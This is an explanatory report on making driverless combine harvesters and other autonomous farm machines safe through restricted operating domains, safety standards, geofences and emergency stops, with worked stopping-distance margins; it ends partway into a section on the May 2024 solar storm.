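# Making Autonomous Farm Machines Safe by Limiting Where They Work and How They Are Stopped

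## Driverless harvesters and the dangers they bring to a farm

An autonomous farm machine does part or all of its task without a person continuously controlling it. Several makers sell autonomous tractors, and in Japan a farmer can also buy an autonomous combine harvester, which cuts a grain crop, threshes it and carries the grain in a tank. These machines don't understand a field the way a farmer does, so engineers make them acceptably safe mainly by restricting their surroundings. The machine works inside one mapped field, people keep out of its way, and it has more than one reliable means of stopping. This approach suits a field better than a public road or shared workplace because a farmer can close off the field and knows what is in it. It is unclear whether the approach can work at all for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves through computer networks, because nobody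 can list in advance what they will encounter.

### What a combine can do to a person

The DRH1200A, a combine from the Japanese manufacturer Kubota, can cut wheat with nobody in the cab. NARO's *コンバイン（普通型）*, a data sheet from Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization, lists a mass of 5,590 kg, a width of 3.64 m and an engine power of 88 kW. A full 2,300-litre tank of wheat adds about 1.7 tonnes. The header at the front has a knife up to 3.12 m wide and, above it, a turning reel whose tines sweep the stalks onto the blade. The farmer drives the outermost lap of the field by hand. From the second lap on, the combine runs unmanned while a supervisor watches from the edge of the field, according to MAFF's *高性能コンバイン（収量等センサ・直進アシスト機能付き）*, a catalogue from Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. The supervisor is also responsible for stopping the machine.

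The obvious danger of a driverless harvester is that it could run somebody over. Ripe wheat is tall enough to hide a child, or an adult who has crouched or collapsed, and a machine weighing several tonnes can kill at walking pace. At even lower speeds, a turning combine can crush someone against a trailer or gatepost.

The header is also dangerous. Its knife can cut a hand, and its reel can catch a sleeve and pull the arm in. The one strong reason to reach into an ordinary combine's header is to clear a blockage. MAFF says that in unmanned work the Kubota clears jammed rice or wheat from the header by itself and then carries on. That removes a reason to put a hand near the knife, but it also means that a stopped header may start turning again though nobody nearby has touched a control.

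Harvesters can also catch fire. Dry chaff and dust from the crop settle around the engine, and a hot exhaust or a failing bearing can ignite them. A driver would smell smoke, but when the cab is empty, the first sign may be flames that the supervisor sees from the far side of the field. Stopping the machine, which deals with nearly every other danger on this list, does not put out the fire and may leave a burning combine in dry wheat.

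Finally, the machine can leave the field because of an error in its map or measured position, or a fault in its steering. The farmer can warn everyone who has a reason to be in the field, but people on the road outside will have had no warning.

A driver guards against all of these hazards, mostly without thinking, and some of the devices on a conventional combine are designed for a machine with a driver aboard. An earlier sheet under the same title, NARO's *コンバイン（普通型）*, covers the Kubota WRH1200A, which steers itself with an operator aboard. It stops driving, cutting and threshing if the cab door opens, and it stops ten seconds after the operator unfastens the seat belt. It also stops if it leans 10 degrees or more for three seconds, if it leans more than 15 degrees even briefly, or if its satellite positioning gets worse. The tilt and positioning stops would be just as useful on an unmanned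 machine, but the door and belt switches would not, because they protect only the operator and do nothing for a person standing in the crop.

### What is on sale, and how many farms use it

Most combine automation on the market reduces the driver's work but still needs the driver in the cab to keep watch. John Deere (2026) described combines for the 2027 model year that automatically adjust five threshing and cleaning settings, within limits the operator enters for grain loss, foreign material and broken grain. AgWeb's *John Deere Details Model Year 2026 Updates, New Machine Capabilities* reported an update that raises and lowers the header automatically, so that the operator can turn hands-free at the end of a row. The MAFF catalogue lists a combine from the Japanese maker Yanmar that steers itself over about nine-tenths of the field once the operator has cut the first lap.

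Combines that run with nobody aboard are much rarer. Kubota's *Shaping Agriculture's Future* presents the DRH1200A, released in 2024, as the world's first combine to work automatically under human monitoring, a claim based on Kubota's own research. The machine is expensive (NARO lists it at 23.1 to 24.5 million yen), and it runs unmanned only in rice and wheat, although with a driver it also harvests soybeans and buckwheat. The Government of Japan (2025) reported that Kubota had shipped around 700 machines in its "Agri Robo" series by 2024, including tractors and rice transplanters. The number that can run unmanned may be smaller, since MAFF lists combines under the same brand name that need an operator on board.

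China has working examples too. In *无人收割机上感受智慧农业的脉动* (2026), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua rode in a driverless combine in Shandong province in June. An engineer started it from a phone and told the reporter not to touch the steering wheel. The combine drove out of its shed, along a farm track and into the wheat, cut its rows and drove back. Xinhua acknowledged that such machines did not yet do most of the harvesting, and the province had assembled 172,000 wheat combines for the season. Technicians said that driverless systems still needed standards, and a local grower asked who would repair one and whether it could cope with irregular plots. Global Times' *Unmanned agricultural machines demonstrate smart farming in China's Guangdong* (2026) pictures an unmanned harvester, but a team from South China Agricultural University was only demonstrating it in Guangdong at the end of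 October.

In North America, the head of the equipment dealers' association told Manitoba Co-operator that he knew of no driverless combine on the market, except perhaps as a prototype (*When can we expect a driverless combine?*, 2024). A sales manager at CNH, the parent company of Case IH and New Holland, guessed that one would arrive in four to five years. The large Western makers' announcements since then fit that guess. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026) promotes retrofit kits for tillage and hauling grain, and sets 2030 as the target for autonomy through the whole crop cycle.

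Tractors are further along. AGCO's tillage kit makes an existing tractor driverless, and *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes it as able to plan and carry out a simple field task with little human input. Adoption is still at an early stage. In September 2026, *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiled a Kentucky grower who plants 2,000 acres with a retrofitted tractor. The next step is remote monitoring. Kubota (2026) plans to sell tractors in Japan from April 2027 that a farmer can monitor from a tablet somewhere else. Until now, the company says, operators have had to stay near the machine. *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (FarmingUK) covers an industry report from Hexagon, which sells positioning equipment for such tractors. One contributor to the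 report expected mostly autonomous machinery to begin reaching dealers in five to ten years, and another thought fully autonomous farms could be several decades off.

The safety problem differs from machine to machine. A tractor tilling bare soil works where almost anything upright is out of place. A combine works in standing crop, and Kubota's engineers found that the radar and laser sensors used on tractors react to the wheat as well as to people. A grain cart is a trailer that a tractor pulls alongside the combine to take its grain, so the tractor has to drive very close to the combine. Raven, a CNH company, sells a system that synchronises the two, though in 2024 people still sat in all the cabs. Picking robots are harder still to make safe, because people cannot always be kept away from them. Salah Issa, who reviewed more than 60 papers for the study behind the University of Illinois'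 *Automated agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensuring safety*, pointed out that some harvesters and pickers are designed to work in the same space as people.

### The order of risk reduction

Machinery engineers deal with hazards like these in the order set by ISO 12100, the basic machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They first try to design the hazard out, for example by making the machine lighter or slower, or by arranging the work so that nobody needs to be near it. Where that fails, they add a safeguard, such as a fixed cover or a device that stops the machine when someone approaches. Only then do they turn to warnings, training and instructions. They follow this order because a hazard that no longer exists cannot hurt anyone, while a guard can break and a warning works only if somebody reads it, believes it and still remembers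 it fourteen hours into a harvest day.

A combine's designer has few options at the start of that order. Taking the driver out removes one person from the danger of a rollover, but the knife has to stay sharp and the front of the header has to stay open for the machine to harvest wheat. Most of the protection therefore has to come from keeping people at a distance and stopping the machine in time.

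Choosing a field with no footpath through it and keeping workers out while the combine runs comes close to designing the hazard out, because it removes the people the machine could hurt. Engineers call the full set of conditions in which a system is meant to work safely its operational design domain. If the boundary that keeps the combine inside the field exists only as coordinates, which the machine compares with its measured position, it is a control function that can fail and should be classed with the guards. The sensors that detect a person also belong in that class. They trigger a protective stop, which the machine's safety system carries out without waiting for a person to act.

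The kill switch comes later in the order of safety measures. "Kill switch" is an everyday term for any device that halts or disables a machine from outside its normal control, and on a farm it usually means an emergency stop that a person triggers. ISO 12100 treats emergency stops as a complement to guards. In a wheat field, the supervisor has to notice the trouble, understand it and press the button, and the combine then has to stop before it reaches anyone in its path. A farm that relied on the button alone would need the supervisor's attention for every hour of the harvest. Signs at the gate and the operator's manual come last.

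The danger left after all this is the residual risk, and the maker has to tell the buyer about it. For the Kubota, it would include the cameras missing a person on the side of the machine that the supervisor cannot see. Nobody can yet estimate this risk well. Issa observed that engineers usually estimate risk from historical data, and that very little of this data is public for autonomous farm machines. Most of the papers in his review dealt with how machines sense obstacles, and only a few with assessing risk.

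### How reliable a stop has to be

Unlike a steel cover, which protects people until someone unbolts it, a protective stop that relies on a camera, a processor, a valve and a brake works only if all four work. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with such systems, requires each safety function to meet a stated level of reliability, which depends on the harm its failure would cause.

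ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a to e. At level a, the controls may fail dangerously, which means the protection is lost, up to about once in 10,000 hours on average. At level d, they must average less than one such failure in a million hours. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 combines, each working 300 hours a year, could have up to 30 dangerous failures a year at level a and up to about one every three years at level d. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, since a person would also have to be in the way at the time.

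ISO 25119, the standard for tractors and farm machinery, uses a similar scale. The required level depends on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid the harm. Harm is harder to avoid when the cab is empty, because no driver is there to feel the steering fail and brake. The controls therefore have to be more dependable.

These figures cover only breakdowns. A camera can work properly and still fail to recognise a man lying in the wheat, and component failure rates don't include that kind of error.

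### The vocabulary of ISO 18497

ISO 18497 is the standard for autonomous farm machinery. Its 2024 edition replaced a single 2018 document with four parts. The first part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), sets out design principles and vocabulary. ISO 18497-2 covers obstacle detection systems, ISO 18497-3 covers the zones in which a machine may run autonomously, and ISO 18497-4 covers ways of checking that the protection works.

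ISO's vocabulary distinguishes between functions and modes, which sales brochures tend to confuse. A function is something the machine does, such as steering or holding an implement at a certain height, and it is automated if it follows defined rules by automatic means. A mode describes whether an operator is in control. In manual mode, an operator controls the functions, even if a computer does much of the work. In autonomous mode, the machine performs them without operator interaction. Starting or stopping a function counts as interaction, but preparing or programming the machine beforehand does not. ISO combines functions and modes into four terms.

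| Term | Functions and modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual non-automated | Only non-automated functions, always in manual mode | The operator raises and lowers the implement |
| Partially automated | Some automated functions, always in manual mode | The machine holds the implement at a height the operator sets |
| Semi-autonomous | Autonomous mode for part of the work, manual mode for the rest | A cultivator works one field by itself, and an operator drives it for other jobs |
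| Autonomous | Autonomous mode for all of the work | A cultivator does all its work without an operator |

By these definitions, the Deere combine that adjusts its own settings is partially automated. The DRH1200A is semi-autonomous because a person drives the first lap, even if the cab is empty afterwards.

ISO chose not to base its terms for farm machines on SAE J3016, the usual scheme for road vehicles, which sorts automation into six levels. A car has one main task, but a combine steers, drives, cuts, threshes and unloads, and each of those functions may have a different degree of automation at the same time. ISO's drafters concluded that no combination of function types and modes could by itself determine which protections every farm machine needs, and they added a note to each of the four terms saying that it is not a level or category of machine. A single grade would also hide differences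 that matter to a bystander, because two combines with the same grade for steering could differ completely in what the header does when somebody walks up to it.

ISO also distinguishes hazardous functions from safety functions. A hazardous function can cause harm even when it works as intended, and ISO gives driving forward as an example. A safety function, such as a protective stop, is one whose failure can immediately raise the risk.

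The standard does not cover forestry, operation on public roads or machines manufactured before its publication in July 2024. The DRH1200A went on sale in January 2024, so the earliest ones are not covered. Part 1 also sets out only principles. ISO expects standards for particular kinds of machine to follow, and where one exists, its requirements take precedence.

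## Restricting the conditions of work

ISO's terms describe how much a machine does by itself, but its safety depends just as much on where it works. A combine that works safely in a dry, level wheat field with nobody nearby may be dangerous in a steep field that walkers cross. The usual remedy is a structured environment, a place that people have arranged or restricted so that the machine meets only conditions its designers allowed for.

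*Review of Technologies, Regulations and Operating Standards* (Baillie, Torrance et al., 2020), a study meant to inform an Australian code of practice, sorts farm environments into structured and unstructured. A machine needs more advanced technology the more freedom it has and the less precisely its surroundings are defined. In an unstructured environment, it might travel to the field by road, refill itself with seed, choose where to start and respond to whatever it encounters. In a highly structured one, an operator brings the machine to the field and sets it up. It then follows a pre-programmed path and a fixed procedure on the headland, the strip at the end of the field where machines turn. If something unexpected happens, it typically halts and alerts the operator.

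By this description, the Kubota combine works in a more structured environment than the combine in Shandong, because a farmer drives the Kubota's first lap, while the Shandong machine drove itself out of a shed and along a farm track.

### Envelopment

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, used "enveloping" more broadly to mean adapting the surroundings to a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher comes with its own envelope, a closed box with racks where water and heat clean the dishes. Factories have long built envelopes for industrial robots within their walls. Floridi thought that driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because they had become intelligent.

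Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, compares a dishwasher with a humanoid robot that washes dishes at the sink and faces problems the dishwasher does not. The humanoid might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. Its task is also vague, because "wash the dishes" could include collecting them from around the house, putting them away and sweeping up a broken glass.

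Robbins was mainly concerned with opaque systems, whose makers cannot explain how they reach a particular decision. He argued that people may accept such a system if they envelop it properly, which requires knowing its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. One of his examples is a program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign. Nobody can trace how it classifies a photograph, but its inputs, outputs and purpose are clear. Knowing the training data matters too, because a program trained mostly on fair-skinned patients does worse on darker skin.

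The same list applies to an unmanned combine. Its function is to harvest wheat, its inputs include camera images and position readings, and its boundary is the edge of the field. If its person detector was trained on photographs, a buyer would want to know whether those photographs included children or people lying down in a crop. A combine differs most from the mole classifier in its outputs. Robbins points out that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could take in live video from all over the world and still do nothing worse than make a legal move. He concludes that a machine whose possible inputs are unknown must have harmless outputs. A combine's outputs are dangerous because it moves several tonnes of metal behind an open knife, so its safety has to come from limiting what it encounters.

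It is not obvious whether "the machine" should mean the whole combine or a part of it, such as its person detector. The detector is easy to describe, since it takes in an image and outputs "person" or "no person", but the combine has dozens of interacting parts. Robbins answers that people should judge the whole machine, because the whole machine acts on them, but that its maker should know the same five things about each part. This seems right, though it asks for less than a farmer needs. A farmer who knows that a detector takes in pictures of fields still does not know how it will classify a particular picture of a man in straw-coloured overalls. Robbins accepts that an enveloped machine may still be very bad at its job.

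An envelope can also be objectionable in itself. Floridi warned that people might adapt to their machines because the machines would not work otherwise, and Robbins wants to know what the envelope would be before anyone introduces the machine. If a farmer closes a footpath for a week so that a combine can run unmanned, the restriction also inconveniences walkers.

### The operational design domain

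Engineers specify the restriction as an operational design domain, or ODD. Under SAE J3016, the road-vehicle scheme, an ODD can cover the place, the weather, the time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic.

An ODD describes the conditions a machine can handle, which may differ from the conditions it meets. ASAM, an association of car makers and suppliers that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, calls the actual conditions the operational domain. If it starts to pour on a combine designed for dry weather, the operational domain changes but the ODD does not, so the combine is working outside its ODD. An ODD is also specific to one system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain*, a 2024 paper, points out that the ODD changes whenever the makers alter the sensors or the design. With a better camera, the same combine might be fit to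 work at dusk in a field where it previously had to stop.

*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, proposes that an ODD should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle is committed to them. For example, an ODD can specify urban roads in daylight, because anyone can look up the streets and the time of sunset, but not motorways on which nobody overtakes, because another driver may pull out at any moment. An ODD without cyclists may be reasonable if the vehicle stays on roads with restricted access. By the same reasoning, a farmer can rely on "no people in the field" only if somebody controls who gets in.

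A domain needs more than a boundary on a map, because the boundary doesn't specify rain or dust conditions and the place inside it can change. Connected Places Catapult recommends stating which changes are acceptable and treating any others as a departure from the domain. On a farm, a newly dug drain would be a worrying change.

### Restrictive and permissive definitions

A restrictive ODD lists the conditions that are allowed ("winter wheat, daylight, clear air") and excludes everything else, while a permissive ODD lists the conditions that are forbidden ("no heavy rain, no fog") and allows everything else. The names are confusing because the restrictive definition is the one that reads like a set of permissions.

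The choice between a permissive and a restrictive list matters when something happens that nobody thought about. Suppose a neighbour burns hedge cuttings and smoke drifts across the wheat. If the permissive list forbids only heavy rain and fog, the combine may carry on in the smoke. Under the restrictive list, which allows only clear air, the combine is outside its domain and should stop.

Engineers usually take the terms for an ODD from a standard vocabulary, which might not include smoke. Connected Places Catapult notes that in that case, a permissive definition leaves it unclear whether smoke is allowed, while a restrictive one still excludes it. No vocabulary can cover everything, so this is a strong reason to prefer restrictive definitions. ASAM recommends them as the default for a domain as a whole, with exceptions allowed in individual statements. ASAM (2025) has since released its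 format for writing ODDs as a full standard.

Engineers also use an ODD to choose their tests, so a restrictive definition can leave gaps in testing. If a later edition of the vocabulary adds "smoke", an older restrictive definition automatically excludes it, and nobody tests the machine in smoke even where smoke is common. An older permissive definition automatically allows smoke, though nobody has designed the machine for it. Connected Places Catapult therefore advises tying each definition to one edition of the vocabulary.

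Either way, the combine does not stop just because a document puts smoke outside its domain. Somebody or something has to notice the smoke.

### A definition for a field that changes

Most of these ideas come from road vehicles. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to farming. The team came from the combine maker CLAAS and the universities of Kempten and Osnabrück, all in Germany. They wanted to describe the agricultural work as well as the driving, because a farm machine changes the place it works in. A combine turns standing wheat into stubble, and it can raise enough dust to hide what lies ahead.

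Their definition covers the process, the scenery, the environment and the moving objects. The scenery includes the crop, soil and slope, while the environment includes weather, light, dust and radio connections. The process, their main addition, covers conditions that change as the machine works, each with a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, crop height might drop from 70 cm to 20 cm when the cutter bar passes. This matters for safety because a person hidden behind standing wheat may be in plain view an hour later, once the wheat has been cut.

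The process part leaves out what happens inside the machine, such as the flow of grain. Engineers would have to account for that elsewhere, because a full grain tank makes the Kubota about 30 per cent heavier and may change how it behaves on a slope.

The definition as a whole restricts the conditions of work, but each item on the list covers everything of its kind unless another entry narrows it. Listing "tractor" allows any tractor. If the list includes "humans", the machine has to be safe around all of them, including toddlers and people asleep in the crop.

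To find gaps, the engineers write short scenarios and compare them with the definition. They build each scenario from seven layers:

- the ground and its shape
- fixed structures
- temporary changes, such as a building site beside the field
- objects, including people and animals
- weather and light
- digital information, such as a planned route
- the agricultural process

The first six layers come from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated cars. If a scenario contains something that the domain's definition excludes, the engineers revise the scenario or the definition. If no scenario covers part of the domain, they write more scenarios. They also remove conditions that the machine cannot handle and check each revision against the hazard analysis. They stop when nobody can find another scenario that would require a change.

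That stopping rule depends heavily on the imagination of the people applying it. Felske and colleagues illustrated the method on paper with two simplified examples, so there is no evidence yet of how many gaps it would miss on a real machine.

Their tillage example also shows how a definition can become more consistent without making anyone safer. They imagined a detector that might mistake a person two metres tall or more for a tree, and excluded people of that height from the domain. The machine would be just as dangerous to those people as before. The exclusion also fails Connected Places Catapult's test of a reasonable limit, because a farmer cannot predict the height of the next person to walk into the field.

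### A combine in wheat

In their wheat example, Felske and colleagues start with few restrictions. The combine works day and night, stopping only for heavy rain or dense fog. Trained staff cut the headland first, which gives the field a clear edge. Other people are allowed in the field only inside farm machinery.

Six scenarios then showed what this description had missed. In one, a tractor raised a cloud of dust, so the team added a limit on visibility. In another, early-morning fog left the grain too damp to cut, so they added a moisture limit. A walker with a dog broke the rule that people stay inside machines, as did a crowd of spectators, some with umbrellas. The team concluded that nobody can effectively prevent such visits in normal work, so they added humans to the domain.

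The table below gives a simplified domain for an unmanned combine. The crop height and dust limit follow their wheat example, and the slope limit comes from their tillage example. The other entries are hypothetical.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Standing winter wheat, 40 to 60 cm tall | The farmer, before work starts |
| Slope | Up to 10 per cent | The farmer beforehand, then a tilt sensor |
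| Dust | Visibility of more than 50 m | Cameras and the supervisor |
| Light | Daylight, without a low sun | The clock and the supervisor |
| Positioning signal | Satellite position accurate to a few centimetres | The receiver, continuously |
| People | Nobody in the field, and a supervisor at its edge | The farmer beforehand, then cameras and the supervisor |

A 10 per cent slope is an angle of about 5.7 degrees. If the machine's wheels or crawlers were two metres apart, a 10 cm rut under the downhill side would add nearly three degrees. The total would still be below 10 degrees, the tilt that stops the other Kubota combine, the WRH1200A, if it lasts three seconds. A slope limit like this therefore leaves some room for ordinary bumps.

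Suppose every condition in the table holds on a bright, calm afternoon. At the corner furthest from the supervisor, a dog chases a hare into the wheat and its owner follows. The owner bends down to put the lead on and is hidden by the crop. The combine is now outside its domain, but its tilt sensor and satellite receiver still give normal readings.

The farmer could deal with this by choosing a field with no path beside it, or by posting someone at the far corner. The alternative is to add people to the domain, as Felske and colleagues did. The maker would then have to show that the combine can detect a person crouching in 60 cm of wheat, and the engineers would have to write new scenarios with children and people lying down. Keeping people out is the better choice where the farmer can manage it, because it removes them from danger and because a farmer can check a gate more easily than a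 detector.

### The safety argument

The case for running a machine inside such a domain rests on four premises:

1. People can list the permitted conditions in advance.
2. The machine is acceptably safe in all of them.
3. Someone or something can tell when they cease to hold.
4. The machine then stops, or does not start.

If all four premises are true, the machine is either working in conditions where it is acceptably safe or standing still, except during the time it takes to notice a change and stop. The argument works even if the machine has no understanding of what it is doing, but it fails if any premise is false.

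ASAM accepts that nobody can specify every aspect of an open environment in advance, but with a restrictive definition the farmer and the maker need to list only the conditions they permit. For one wheat field that list is fairly short, and the farmer knows the crop, the slope and the electricity pole in the corner. In their tillage example, Felske and colleagues narrowed the domain from fields across Europe to fields in Germany, because collecting data on every European condition would have been too complex, and a single farm is a narrower domain still. The difficult entries are dust and people, which can change after the farmer has checked the field.

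Safety throughout the domain is harder to establish. If engineers tested each of the six conditions in the table at three values, they would have 3⁶, or 729, combinations. A seventh condition would raise the total to 2,187. Fixing one condition in advance, such as the type of crop, cuts the number by two-thirds, so a narrow domain also needs far fewer tests. Tests involving people need to be especially varied, and Felske and colleagues call for including people who differ in skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour. They also want tests beyond the limits of the domain, to see what the machine does there.

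Baillie and colleagues found in 2020 that the industry lacked agreed performance expectations and test protocols for autonomous farm machines. The 2024 edition of ISO 18497 filled part of that gap. Restricting a machine's surroundings does little about some dangers, such as fire, that can arise even within the permitted operating conditions.

The weakest of the four premises is that the system will notice when conditions change. Connected Places Catapult explains that a system at the edge of its domain may detect the limit and fall back to a suitable condition, or it may miss the limit and behave in ways nobody designed. Monitoring systems have limits too, so some risk always remains. The Catapult's example is an asteroid landing on a motorway, which no reasonable regulator would expect every vehicle to recognise.

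Some conditions are easy to monitor. A satellite receiver can report a lost correction signal, and a tilt sensor can measure a slope. The crop needs checking only before work starts, unless a storm flattens it later. Dust is harder to deal with because the cloud that takes the combine outside its domain can also block the cameras that should detect people. A sensible design would stop the machine when its cameras are blocked. The hardest change to detect is a person entering tall wheat on the far side of the machine.

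Standards for road vehicles offer limited help here. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to describe the vehicles' operating domains but does not cover requirements for monitoring the conditions. *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), British guidance on applying ISO 34503, deals with how to write the descriptions.

Stopping is generally safer in a field than on a road. A combine that stops in wheat loses working time, but there is seldom traffic behind to run into it. Its stopping distance and the reliability of its controls still matter.

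Not starting may be harder, because it can depend on whether the farmer is willing to wait. A farmer with ripe wheat and rain forecast for the morning has a strong reason to keep harvesting into dusk. If the restrictions ruled out a fifth of a combine's 300 working hours a year, the farmer would lose 60 hours at the busiest time. Software can prevent the machine from starting after sunset or without a good positioning signal, but it cannot easily confirm that somebody has checked the far corner of the field for walkers.

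One objection is that a field is less orderly than a marked road. It lacks lanes, signs and right-of-way rules, it has ruts, flattened crop and animals, and the combine changes it with every pass. Baillie and colleagues similarly note that people, animals, vehicles and severe weather intermittently disturb farm work.

Much of this disorder, however, threatens the harvest more than people. Farm machines generally travel at 20 km/h or less, which Felske and colleagues say lets them stop within a short distance. Few people have a reason to walk through ripe wheat. A single owner can also close the field or postpone the work, while nobody has that control over an open public road or the internet.

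Low speed helps only if something triggers the stop in time, and owning a field does not keep out trespassers or walkers with a right to cross it. The case for relying on low speed and private land is strongest for a large, enclosed field far from houses. On a small plot beside a village, the farmer would have to depend much more on the machine detecting people.

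## The field boundary

Even in a large, enclosed field, somebody has to give the combine the field's boundaries. People often confuse three kinds of boundary. The legal edge of the farm is the limit of what the farmer owns or rents. A physical barrier is a hedge, ditch, wall or fence. A geofence is a boundary that exists only as map coordinates, which the machine compares with its measured position.

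The legal edge, the physical barrier and the geofence rarely coincide. The legal edge might run down the middle of a stream, with a hedge growing two metres inside it. The geofence has to lie inside the hedge, because a combine that stopped on the legal edge would already be in the water. The lines also differ in what they stop. The legal edge matters in court but doesn't physically stop anyone. A hedge stops most walkers, though perhaps not a combine weighing more than five tonnes. A geofence affects only the machine that has its coordinates, so a walker can cross it without knowing it is there.

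### What ISO 18497-3 covers

A draft of ISO 18497-1 (ISO, 2022) defines an autonomous operating zone as the designated area in which machines work in autonomous mode. ISO 18497-3 (ISO, 2024) covers unintended excursions, when a machine crosses the zone's boundary by mistake. It sets out principles for detecting the boundary, monitoring the system, keeping it within its operating limits and dealing with faults. It also covers what the maker must tell the farmer about safe working and residual risk.

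ISO 18497-3 does not specify where the zone should be, whether its boundary should be physical or virtual, or what kind of hedge or ditch would be good enough. A maker could therefore follow the standard and still sell a combine that stays inside a badly chosen zone, such as one with a school path running through it.

An annex to the European edition matches the standard's clauses to the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive and lists the requirements on stopping, starting and stability as "not covered". A maker therefore needs other standards to show that a combine stops after detecting its boundary.

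A 2022 draft of part 3, whose wording ISO may since have changed, is more specific about how detection can fail. It distinguishes systems that perceive a boundary, for example with a camera or laser, from systems such as virtual fences and buried wires (ISO, 2022). Crops, dust or fog can hide a boundary from a camera, and a laser can point at the sky when the machine pitches on rough ground. Dust does not affect a virtual fence, but an error in satellite positioning puts the fence in the wrong place.

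### From the survey to the stop

Enforcing the field boundary starts with a survey. AgXeed, a Dutch maker of driverless tractors, says that a person it has trained and certified must survey the field and its fixed objects before anyone can send the tractor a task. A surveyor can record the edge by carrying a satellite receiver along it. A first lap driven by hand, like the Kubota's, can also record the outer edge, but it does not record a well in the middle of the field.

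Next, the machine measures its position with a satellite receiver, which on its own can be off by several metres. With RTK correction, a reference station at a known point nearby measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the machine. Terry Griffin, an economist at Kansas State University who studies precision farming, told Farm Progress that this brings accuracy close to one centimetre.

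That figure describes the position of the antenna, but the header usually reaches the boundary first. The software therefore has to place the outline of the whole machine on the map and work out where its widest part will go. The machine sweeps a wider track in a turn. The Kubota is 3.64 m wide, so on a straight run its sides are 1.82 m from its centre line. If it were 6 m long and turned on the spot about its centre, its corners would reach 3.5 m from that centre.

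The software then compares the predicted path with the geofence. If the path reaches the geofence, the machine should slow down and, if necessary, make a protective stop. Ordinary steering should already have turned the combine by then, so the geofence matters mainly when the steering or the planned route is wrong.

When the positioning signal degrades, the machine can stop at once or continue for a short time, estimating its position from motion sensors and wheel speed. NovAtel, which makes positioning equipment, promotes the second method as a way to avoid unnecessary stops. But the estimate gets worse the farther the machine travels. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the machine will be almost 90 cm off its line after 50 m. A cautious design would let it continue only while the possible error is smaller than the safety margin.

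AgXeed's tractor keeps working for 20 minutes after losing its internet connection. It can still receive satellite signals during that time, but a machine that gets its RTK corrections over a mobile network could lose those corrections.

AgXeed also claims that its geofence "can never be crossed, not even with one millimeter". A system that measures position to the nearest centimetre or so cannot guarantee that, so a geofence has to sit far enough inside the real edge to allow for error.

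### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a combine is heading straight for the edge of the field. The margin is the distance from the edge at which its antenna must trigger the stop:

margin = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + position error + overhang

The delay is the time from when the antenna reaches the trigger point until the brakes take hold, and the machine travels speed × delay in that time. It then takes speed ÷ deceleration seconds to stop, averaging half its original speed, so it travels another speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). Overhang is the distance from the antenna to the front of the machine.

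The table assumes a delay of one second, braking at 2 m/s² and a header that reaches 3 m ahead of the antenna. None of these values comes from a particular machine.

| Part of the margin | At 2 m/s | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the delay | 2.0 m | 5.6 m |
| Travel while braking | 1.0 m | 7.7 m |
| Overhang | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Total with a position error of 3 cm | 6.0 m | 16.3 m |
| Total with a position error of 9 m | 15.0 m | 25.3 m |

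A large positioning error adds more to the margin than all other factors combined at 2 m/s. At 20 km/h (about 5.6 m/s), the combine travels about 13 m before it stops, even with perfect positioning.

The assumed deceleration applies to level ground. When the combine heads down the 10 per cent slope allowed in the previous section, gravity reduces its deceleration by almost 1 m/s². This roughly doubles its braking distance, to 2 m at a speed of 2 m/s and about 15 m at 20 km/h. Wet stubble would lengthen it further.

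A large margin leaves more wheat uncut. Because the header reaches 3 m beyond the antenna, a combine approaching at 2 m/s would leave about 3 m uncut at the edge with good positioning, and about 12 m if the design had to allow for a 9 m error. In a square field of four hectares, those strips would contain 6 and 23 per cent of the crop. The Kubota's header is up to 3.12 m wide, so the lap that a person drives by hand would cut the narrow strip, but the wide strip would need four laps.

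The combine can also slow down near the edge instead of keeping the same distance at every speed. Rearranging the first two terms of the formula gives the highest speed from which it can stop in the distance left, after subtracting overhang and position error:

permitted speed = √((deceleration × delay)² + 2 × deceleration × distance) − deceleration × delay

With the same assumptions, this gives 2 m/s with 3 m remaining and about 0.8 m/s with 1 m remaining. Slowing down doesn't reduce the allowance for position error, though. If a combine relies on the geofence alone and its receiver's position is off by 9 m, it will cross the edge at any speed.

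### Wrong maps

A combine can measure its position perfectly and still leave the field if the map is wrong. Someone may have moved a fence or dug a drain since the survey, or the surveyor may have made a mistake. The whole boundary can also be offset if the surveyor and the farmer use correction services with different reference points.

*How May's Geomagnetic Storms Impacted 2024 Planting Season* (Newman, 2024) collects farmers' accounts of guidance trouble. A Maryland contractor spent the winter mapping fields with RTK and found in spring that some were about 10 feet (3 m) off. He first noticed this in April, before that year's large solar storm, and said the local dealer blamed a volcano. Another farmer said a neighbour's field edge was off by four rows of crop, also about 3 m, and the neighbour apparently hadn't noticed.

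These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have established what caused the errors. They are still worrying because a 3 m shift would use up the whole distance the combine in the table needs to stop from 2 m/s. A simple precaution would be to drive the machine to a gatepost with known coordinates before each job and check that the measured position matches.

### The solar storm of May 2024

The opposite failure, an accurate map but a wrong position reading, affected many American farms at once when a geomagnetic storm struck on 10 May 2024, in the middle of corn planting. *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) calls the storm the most intense in over two decades.

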